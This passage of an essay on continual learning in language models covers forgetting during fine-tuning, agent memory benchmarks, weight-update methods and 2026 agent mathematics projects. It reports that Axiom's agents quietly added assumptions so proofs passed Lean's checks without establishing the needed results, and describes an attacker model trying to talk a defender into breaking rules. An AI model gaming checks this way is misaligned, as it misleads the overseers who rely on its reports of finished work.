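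Suppose everyone in group A comes from Norway, and everyone in group B and all the new people come from France. Early in training, the model can reduce its error fastest by favouring French towns for everybody. This pushes all its internal representations in the same direction, which hides the Norwegian answers but hardly changes the differences between Norwegians. Later, the model learns which French town each new person comes from. Normalisation keeps each representation at a fixed overall size, so a large shared push leaves little room for these individual details. Training therefore shrinks the push, and the Norwegian answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts have been building up, and those do erase knowledge.

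When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared push, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each change to the weights. But when the new people resembled both groups, there was no shared push to remove, and forgetting was slow, steady and lasting from the start.

A second cause lies in the last layer of a language model, which holds a list of weights for every token, called its output embedding. These weights determine how likely the model is to choose that token next. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked at what happens when a model trains on Korean and many English tokens never come up. At every step, training makes each absent token slightly less likely. The slopes are tiny, but they always point the same way, and the usual training method, Adam, enlarges them:

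step = learning rate × average slope ÷ (typical size of the slope + ε)

The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸. If a slope is steady at a tiny 10⁻⁷, the fraction is about 0.91, so the weight moves at almost full speed. Han and colleagues raised ε for the output embeddings only. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the fraction falls to 0.001 and the weight barely moves.

They tried this in eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In seven of them, the change removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. The exception was a small model that had already collapsed at the learning rate they used. The change helps much less when the new data uses familiar words, and it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting with English instructions.

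The choice of new data also affected forgetting far more than model size did. A model with 410 million weights forgot eight times as much after learning Korean as after learning code. Compared with that model, one more than three times as large forgot 22% less after Korean, about the same after code and 30% more after mathematics.

The share of forgetting that is only lost access depends on how the new data relates to the old, so no single figure describes it. Hidden knowledge is also not always easy to recover. Han and colleagues could prevent the loss by changing one setting, but when they waited until training had finished and then restored the drifted embeddings, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

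### Learning from one's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate good answers. They tested both methods on mathematics, science questions and software tool use with a model of 3 billion weights, and on a simulated robot arm. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly unchanged, while imitation damaged them.

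They found that they could predict the damage from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, without testing it on any old ones. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(answer before) × ln [p(answer before) ÷ p(answer after)]

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, which a model gives 45% of the time each, and a wrong one, which it gives 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning reduces the wrong answer to 1% and splits the rest evenly, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.14. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always gives the first answer, it may end up giving that answer 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence in the second case is 1.59, eleven times as large. Most of that larger change is unnecessary for accuracy, and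 it can disturb the model's other knowledge.

A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in small image networks and 71% in language models. How far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, which may help to explain why methods that limit changes to the weights often work less well than hoped.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation because it also penalizes wrong answers. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one also trained on its own wrong answers. A model trained on other people's correct answers and another model's wrong ones forgot about as much as one trained by ordinary imitation. So the advantage comes from using the model's own answers. In the small networks, imitation even caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning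 when the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions and trained on those.

Harmon and colleagues, however, found similar forgetting after imitation and after reinforcement learning in the finished models they examined. Those models also differed in their data and amount of training. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing models at equal skill on the same task. But they ran it mainly on a relatively small model, and they say nobody knows whether the rule holds for frontier models.

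Reinforcement learning can't replace imitation everywhere. It strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally, so it does little when the model never gets the answer right. A model that has never seen Korean won't produce a good Korean essay by chance, and a model can't guess a company's new prices.

### What it costs to remember

In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of a meeting of 23 researchers in October 2025, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues write that the prevailing way to update a model is to retrain it from scratch, which they call unsustainable. The main alternative is to continue pretraining the existing model on new data mixed with some of the old data, as in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that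 even 1% of old data in the mix helped reduce forgetting during fine-tuning.

The difference in cost is large. Suppose a developer has spent 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining a model with 10 trillion tokens, and then updates it ten times with a trillion new tokens each time. Retraining means going through 11 trillion tokens for the first update, 12 trillion for the second and so on up to 20 trillion. If old data makes up a tenth of the mix, each update by continued pretraining needs only 1.1 trillion:

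retraining = 11 + 12 + … + 20 = 155 trillion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

continued pretraining = 10 × (1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 11 trillion tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Retraining costs 14 times as much as continued pretraining, and more than GPT-6 Astra's entire training run. Even if half the training data had to be old, continued pretraining would need only 20 trillion tokens. Including the old data to prevent forgetting would then double the cost of training on the new data, which a large developer could easily afford.

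The saving matters only if the continued model is as good as a retrained one, and the evidence on that is mixed. At the October meeting, Darshan Patil presented protein models that could predict better after continued pretraining than after ordinary training. Timm Hess presented early results in which a model trained on data in sequence did worse than one trained on all of it together, and forgetting did not fully explain the difference.

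Developers can also reduce forgetting by training for longer or by accepting that the model learns less. Marek and colleagues found that smaller training steps reduce forgetting, but steps a tenth as large require about ten times as many to learn the same material. Replay let them use large steps safely, so the steps it saves can make up for the training it adds. Without extra training, replay means the model learns less new material. Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and replaced 59 of the new ones with replay. The worst loss on an old test shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on the new medical questions also shrank, from 1.17 points to 0.49.

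*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Large models lost a much smaller share, but each bit of progress had taken so much more computing that their loss was greater when measured in hours of computing.

For a developer with one large shared model, then, preventing forgetting mostly takes extra computation, and fairly little of it as long as the model has spare capacity. Once the model is full, the developer also needs a bigger one. Both are engineering problems by the definitions used here. The computation grows quickly if every user needs a separate copy. On the same figures, training one copy on a million new tokens a day, with a tenth of the mix from old data, takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. For a million users, that comes to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, or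 forty times the original pretraining run.

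## Can a deployed model go on learning?

A model could keep all its old abilities and still learn nothing from its work. After a session ends, a continual learner has to retain what it learned without losing much else, and each thing it learns should make the next easier to learn. Unlike Lampinen's mathematician, language models mostly don't meet that last requirement.

New knowledge can go into the weights or into something outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well AI agents improve at professional work, covers both with one formula:

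(new weights, new notes) = update(old weights, old notes, experience)

"Notes" here means everything the software around the model keeps for it, including memories, saved procedures and records of past work. Commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex learn through their notes. They follow set rules for saving memories and skills, although the model has some choice about what to save.

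### Memory outside the weights

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context. A context of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models now accept more than a million tokens. When the context fills up, the agent has to rely on summaries and saved documents.

A reader's comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a method that keeps long texts out of the model's context. The model works in a programming environment where it can search the text, print parts of it or pass pieces to other copies of itself. The method improved GPT-5's results on long documents at about the same median cost, but took several times as long.

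The essay argues that people need lasting changes in their brains because their working memory holds only about ten things. A mind whose working memory took a lifetime to fill might not need such changes.

However, a large working memory is expensive. For every token in its context, a transformer stores two lists of numbers in each layer. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, that comes to:

2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 80 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 330 kilobytes per token

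The essay allows 500,000 tokens for memories. In this model they would fill 164 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold, and the chips would have to reread all of it for each new token. Newer designs reduce this several-fold. Files on a disk use almost no computing resources until the model opens them, but the model has to select the right ones. A model can therefore keep an almost unlimited number of notes but consider only a limited amount of text at once.

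### How much agents learn from their notes

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested this by running each system twice. In one run it carried its experience from each problem to the next, and in the other it started every problem afresh. They then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points available. A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however high its score.

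In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

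The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. In a task about patient survival, no system found the patterns that experts had confirmed were learnable.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2%. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* put Mem0 ahead of plain context, at 22.4% to 18.9%. It still listed only the twelve systems from June, so it can't show how much the autumn's models have improved.

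Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests newer models on the opening of an obscure board game, in which a player explores a wilderness and can reach up to 21 objectives. Each model plays ten games and takes notes, and its result is the better of its last two games. Epoch AI measures the effect of practice by comparing this result with one from a run of only two games.

At the end of July 2026, models reached no more objectives with ten games than with two, and sometimes fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more with ten games in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two or three more. GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player on average, although that could partly reflect how well it plays before any practice.

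Models seem to have got better at learning from notes within a few months, with no change in how their weights work. This supports the view that earlier models were poor at taking notes. An outside audit in July had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. But the improvement may not continue with practice. Epoch AI also ran tests with 18 games until September, and the extra games made little difference.

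Notes can also cause a kind of forgetting. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compared methods on Gemini 3.6 Flash as the tasks changed. One method, GEPA, keeps rewriting a single set of instructions that applies to every task. It adapted best to the current group of tasks but lowered performance on the others by 4.3 percentage points. ReasoningBank saves separate lessons and uses each one only on tasks like the one it came from. It lowered performance by only 1.9 points but learned about half as much. As with shared weights, a change to shared instructions that helps one task can harm another.

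The benefit of notes also depends heavily on the order of the work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences in which later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions with sequences that didn't guarantee this. On the reusable sequences, some memory designs clearly learned better than others. On the rest, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. In *ContinualSkillBench*, where tasks build on one another, doing them in order generally helped too, but by very different amounts across models and subjects. Real jobs contain both kinds of work, so gains measured on tasks chosen to allow reuse probably overstate what an employer would see.

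*Continual Learning Exam* is less encouraging. Each of its tasks has five levels. In one task, the system compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug in it and later writes a warning for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with a second attempt after feedback.

Most of that low score comes from the marking. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. Opus 5 passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the tasks it reached at each successive level. A level has about 27 checklist items and the agent must get every one right, so an agent with a 99% chance on each item would still fail about a quarter of the levels. The experiment also didn't include a run that reset the agent's memory before each task, so it doesn't show how much the agent gained from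 experience.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

The simplest test of learning in the weights is to teach a model one fact after another and count how many it can still use. In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*) did this with 20 invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They used Qwen3 models, mainly the version with 4 billion weights.

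For each fact they trained an adapter, a small addition to the weights, and merged it into the model before starting the next. Engineers call this method LoRA. For a grid of weights W, the adapter consists of two much smaller grids, A and B:

new weights = W + (B × A)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B can have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A can have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

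Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. O'Neill and colleagues then asked the models new questions. Some required only recalling the fact, while others required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

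Models that learned a single fact through repetition often stated it when the question asked for something else. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted such answers than when they required the exact answer. When models learned from varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher. In the off-policy version, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote in advance. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given each next token. After the twentieth fact, the models answered this share of strictly marked questions about the first nineteen:

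| Training for each fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation | 27% to 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

A second set of facts gave 2.9% for repetition and 36.8% for varied examples.

Whether a fact survived depended mostly on how the model learned later facts. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when it learned the later ten by repetition, and 44% to 48% when it learned them from varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A developer can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because careless training later can still make it unusable.

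Many of the lost facts left a trace. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact, but in the median case it kept 69% of the increase in the log-probability of the fact's original statement. This resembles the hidden knowledge that Palit and colleagues found, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the answers were recoverable. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact.

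Even with varied examples, teaching the model 20 facts also lowered its score on 100 unrelated questions and exercises from 81.0% to 62.3%. Few people would accept an assistant that lost nearly a quarter of its general score to learn 20 facts.

The same damaged model did much better with notes. When the relevant fact was in its prompt, it answered 77% of the questions that required it to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge, compared with about 46% from its weights alone.

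Models may still be able to learn by changing their weights, though these results rule out a simple recipe for it. O'Neill and colleagues trained on each fact alone, without replay, whereas Marek and colleagues found that replaying a model's own text prevented almost all of the general damage in their test. The invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, which probably made them harder to learn. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so some of the advantage of varied examples may come from the smaller changes.

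### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues published in 2025, tries to confine new knowledge to weights that little else uses. It works in three steps:

1. The developer builds the model with a memory layer, a table of about a million slots. Each token uses only the few slots that match it best.

2. The software counts how often the new text uses each slot and how many batches of ordinary text also use it. It then scores the slot:

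   score = share of use in the new text × ln[(number of ordinary batches + 1) ÷ (number that use the slot + 1)]

3. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

Suppose the software checks 1,000 ordinary batches. A slot that all of them use scores zero, because ln(1,001 ÷ 1,001) is zero. If only ten batches use a slot, the logarithm is 4.5, so the slot scores high when the new text uses it heavily.

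Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with about a billion weights and then tested it on older questions. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered its score by 89%, and LoRA lowered it by 71%. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned just as much new material and its score fell by only 11%.

That is a big improvement, but O'Neill and colleagues also found that making successive adapters overlap less hardly changed accuracy on earlier facts. They added a penalty that cut the overlap by more than half, from an already small 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without. Keeping updates apart isn't always enough to preserve earlier facts, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same facts at the scale of a leading model.

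### Learning from feedback on the job

A worker learns from mistakes as well as facts. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that lets a deployed model do something similar. The model had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as the defending model improved, so training the defender once in advance could not solve the problem.

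They used Qwen3 with 8 billion weights and two H100s, one to run the model and the other to train its adapter at the same time:

1. The model handles a conversation, and a checker scores whether it kept the rules.
2. The system stores the conversation and score in a replay buffer.
3. Once the buffer holds enough examples, the trainer picks some at random and updates the adapter.
4. The system loads the new adapter into the running model.
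5. It discards examples after a set number of updates, because they increasingly reflect how an older version of the model behaved.

The update has to allow for the age of each example. For every token, the trainer compares the probability that the model gives it now with the probability it gave at the time:

ratio = probability now ÷ probability then

objective for each token = min(ratio × credit, limited ratio × credit)

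The credit is positive for tokens that helped and negative for tokens that hurt. The limited ratio stays within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a helpful token is already 30% more likely than it was, the objective doesn't reward any further increase. Without this limit, a few old conversations could change the model far too much.

The methods differed mainly in how they assigned credit. PPO and REINFORCE++ used the checker's scores. The third, SDPO, which Jonas Hübotter and colleagues published in 2026, uses self-distillation. The model rereads its own answer with feedback in the prompt, and the method checks how the probability of each token changes:

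credit = ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without it)

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 10% to 2%, its credit is −1.6. A score shows only that an answer was bad, but this credit also shows which words to change.

Fallah and colleagues ran 100 scenarios in five groups and tested the model after each group. These were its success rates at keeping the rules:

| Method | Groups it had not met yet | All groups at the end | Average loss on earlier groups |
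|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not applicable | 27.2% | not applicable |
| Examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

This is the best evidence here that changing the weights can work better than putting experience in the context. The 75.2% includes scenarios that the model had trained on, so the 61.2% on groups it had not trained on is better evidence of learning. But the task was narrow, and an 8-billion-weight model may be much worse than a leading one at using examples in its context. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only within this task, so the model may have become worse at other tasks.

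In 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train a model on expert demonstrations, with a copy of the model that sees the demonstration teaching a copy that doesn't. They reported that one model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. On-policy distillation did much worse on O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts. One plausible reason is that a model can already do much of what a new skill requires, while a false claim about melting metal contradicts what it has already learned.

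### Weights that change as the model reads

In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights to the text it is processing. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that this counts as continual learning only if the useful changes carry over to later work.

Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small network that acts as a memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how it learns. The model turns each piece of text into a key and a value, much like a question and its answer. The memory tries to predict the value from the key, and the slope of its error shows how surprising the text was. It then updates itself:

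change = (momentum × last change) − (step size × slope)

new memory = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory + change

Familiar text produces a small gradient and barely changes the memory, while surprising text changes it more. During ordinary training, the model learns how quickly to store and discard information.

Nested Learning's HOPE design extends this idea from one memory to several blocks of weights. New information enters the fast-changing blocks first and can gradually influence the slower ones, much as the neocortex learns from the hippocampus in McClelland and colleagues' theory.

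The researchers also fitted the blocks to an existing Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. They then gave it material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model working from its context lost most of its skill in the first language when given the second. With three levels of memory, the new model did almost as well as if it had been given only one language.

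Translation is a better test than recalling isolated facts because it requires the model to use many rules together. But learning two languages in succession is a much smaller task than learning on the job in an office for a year, and the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights.

### What personal weights would cost

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each has a personal adapter of 100 megabytes:

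10⁹ users × 10⁸ bytes = 10¹⁷ bytes = 100 petabytes

Storing that much data would cost $10 million at an assumed $100 a terabyte, a small expense for a large AI company. Each adapter could hold 50 million 16-bit weights. Language models can store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight, so each adapter could store 12 to 25 megabytes of knowledge, equivalent to at least 20 novels in plain text.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points to a more serious cost. Users with personal weights can't all share a single read of the model. The size of this problem depends on how much of the model is personal. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read a shared model of 70 gigabytes. If it serves 20 people, their adapters add:

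reading 20 adapters = 20 × 10⁸ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.6 milliseconds

The adapters slow each step by only about 3% and take 2 gigabytes of scarce memory, far less than 500,000 tokens of notes would. If all 70 gigabytes were specific to one user, each user would need a whole chip, at roughly 20 times the cost. Titans changes only its memory network, but HOPE can change almost all of its weights, so a personal version of HOPE would be expensive to run.

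Even a whole chip might be affordable for some jobs. At $2.50 an hour, an H100 costs about $22,000 a year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that companies pay over $200,000 for a senior engineer and might pay for a model that knew their code and habits well. Free chatbot users bring in far too little money for that, but shared updates like Cursor's would be cheaper and can happen as often as every five hours.

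Daily training for every user would cost far more than storage. A developer can test a fixed model before release, but if each user's copy goes on changing, the developer would also have to check that each one was still safe, because it may start to comply with requests it used to refuse. These are engineering problems, because smaller updates, cheaper chips and automatic tests would all help with them.

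### Is there an overhang?

An overhang is a stock of unused capability that one missing piece could suddenly release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in early 2026, argues that AI may be in this position. Models already hold more knowledge in their weights than any person, and they can learn new patterns quickly from their contexts. They lack only a way to store what they learn from the context in their weights. The essay compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the past but can't form new memories. Even these people can get better at tracing a shape in a mirror without remembering that they practised, while a model with fixed weights and no notes can't improve this way.

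If Titans, Nested Learning or something similar works at full scale, a large model could begin to accumulate skills soon after developers add the method. According to the essay, this could shorten the path to general AI considerably. The essay also suggests that updating a model's weights may achieve more than putting notes in its context, because a model probably recombines ideas it already has when it works from context, while new training could form ideas it lacks.

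The best objection comes from a reader who thinks the bottleneck is data. Developers train models on long texts such as books and PDFs, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Titans may already be able to learn on the job, but nobody would know, because nobody has trained it on examples of that kind of learning. Another reader answered that a deployed model would get plenty of experience from its own work. The first replied that the model must learn how to learn before it can make good use of that experience.

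This objection doesn't rule out a sudden advance, since a rich company could pay for the right data. The reader suggests two other routes: a design that favours this kind of learning from the start, or reinforcement learning on tasks that require it. Reinforcement learning is expensive and needs tasks without loopholes. But the objection means that making Titans or HOPE larger might not be enough.

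The experiments also leave a problem that more storage or cheaper serving would not solve. Fallah and colleagues used a checker to test whether the model had followed the rules, and O'Neill and colleagues chose the facts and had another model write the examples. In an office, the model would have to select for itself what was worth learning from the day, check that it had interpreted it correctly and work out how to practise it. Lampinen's observation that nobody has a general method for this still holds. None of these experiments has shown a model learning its hundredth task faster because it had learned the previous ninety-nine.

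## Can a model with fixed weights be generally intelligent?

Deployed models have difficulty learning from experience, but this is a barrier to general AI only if general AI has to learn that way. Sutton thinks it obviously does. Lampinen doubts it, and the AI results of 2026 give him some support.

### Frozen skills

The case that general AI needs lasting learning starts from what people mean by a skill. If someone can play a game well, we expect them to adjust when an opponent tries something strange. AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had:

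35 years × 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 23 years of practice

Even on that very generous count, AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much. It also stopped learning before it played in the league. Some top players suspected that its results levelled off because the league had only about 200 places in each region, so the same people played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. A program that has stopped learning might win a five-game match played in an afternoon but lose a hundred-game match spread over a month.

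On this view, most jobs are like the longer match, because customers, prices and colleagues keep changing. A model with fixed weights has many skills but can't update them. Letting the weights change wouldn't be enough. If a model needs thousands of times more examples than a person, a month at work will never provide enough of them, even if the model forgets none. The objection is therefore mainly about slow learning, and preventing forgetting would leave most of it unanswered.

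In late 2025, people who argued this way could still say that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. They did not see how a system that adapts so slowly could do research as a person does. Their view was therefore testable, and it was tested sooner than they expected.

### Memory as a tenth of intelligence

Some researchers include lasting memory in their definition of general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and give each one 10% of the total score. One of these abilities is long-term memory storage. Four of its ten points are for linking things together, such as a face with a name, or a company's accounts with a formatting rule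 explained earlier in the week. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for recalling details exactly, such as an address mentioned that morning.

GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for memory storage. Memory storage was GPT-5's largest single deficit, but it accounted for only 10 of the 43 points the model lost. GPT-5 lost the rest mostly on speed, vision, working memory and accurately retrieving what it already knew.

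A model that stores nothing can therefore score at most 90%, which is not AGI by this definition. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks equal weights are too lenient, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can really be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which punish a single weakness far more than ordinary averages do. For a system that is perfect at nine abilities and has none of the tenth:

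ordinary average = (9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

geometric mean = (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The published figures imply that each zero was replaced with a tiny number, about 0.0001%. The geometric mean would be 25% with that substitute and 63% with a substitute of 1%, so the penalty for having no memory depends on a value that nobody measured.

The memory tests don't examine a model's internals, so a model could recall the address from good notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks with weeks of accumulated material, and that looking up facts in a database can't replace a memory of experience. They suggest instead an adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. But how well the workarounds perform is an empirical question, and agents got noticeably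 better at using notes during 2026. Two examiners could also give the same product very different scores if they disagreed about whether the notes belong to the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that other important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including one that does all AI research and development without human help. A model could therefore transform AI research without meeting their definition of AGI.

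### What the agents of 2026 kept, and where

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can, given a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

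The weights changed during those 88 hours. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, and when a further-trained version became available, staff moved the agents onto it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the extra training used anything the agents had found. So the result doesn't clearly show what a model with fixed weights can do, and it isn't evidence that a model learned from its own work.

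The agents are known to have shared their findings as text. Agents in the same group sent each other 2.7 million messages about the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, and staff put that solution into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, and the winning group received this kind of help. The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in all, an average of 13 million each, which is far more than a context of a million tokens could hold.

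How much the agents discovered themselves is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI denied this, though its full solution used a similar method.

The October result was a different kind of work, the rewriting of an existing proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages, shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days while the agents rewrote it. The agents began with a plan, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published in *The Classification of Finite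 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the plan had 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed through a public list on GitHub. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. Axiom used a changing mix of models and did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any model's weights changed during the work.

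People did some of the learning. Early on, agents often completed a proof by quietly adding an assumption. These proofs passed Lean's checks but didn't establish what the project needed, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October the whole team finished only one milestone, because the remaining tasks were too big for the agents to judge their own progress. Staff then split the work into smaller pieces and made agents explain how the pieces would fit together. When an agent found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper, Axiom consulted two experts on the theory, and the new approach depended on an idea one of them had published in 1976. The agents used that idea to construct and prove a new theorem.

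Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September, clearly shows the memory problem. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could then find something useful to prove without remembering what the team had done. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model's weights changed during the 11 days of work.

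In all three projects, the agents are known to have kept their progress outside the weights, in messages, plans and checked proofs. Mathematics suits this unusually well because once Lean has verified a lemma, any agent can use it without knowing how it was proved. An editor's sense of what an audience likes is much harder to write down, and no program can check it.

The prediction that such systems could not do research has failed, at least in mathematics. A defender could reasonably argue that 10,000 agents with a shared record aren't frozen, since the record keeps changing. But the defender would then be accepting that a system can adapt without storing what it learns in its weights.

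### Keeping up with the news

Forecasting tests whether a model can cope with events that happened after its training. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasters with ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots as a team trailed the professionals by 20 points on a scale where zero means a tie. In summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

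Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process. It adapts to new events mainly by reading about them. This is evidence against the claim that any change in the world leaves a model with fixed weights helpless. But forecasting is a limited test, because a forecaster can look up most of what matters, and a question about an election doesn't require the kind of knowledge gained from working with the same client for a year.

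### What the forecasters missed

If hardware, electricity or forgetting had been about to halt AI, the people who expected slow progress should have forecast the past 18 months best, but they did worst. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

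The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of around 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

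This is good evidence that the three obstacles did not stop progress in 2025 and 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2030, when chips and power will cost far more if present trends continue. It also tests lasting learning only indirectly. A FrontierMath question gives the model a complete problem, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could get better at one job over six months.

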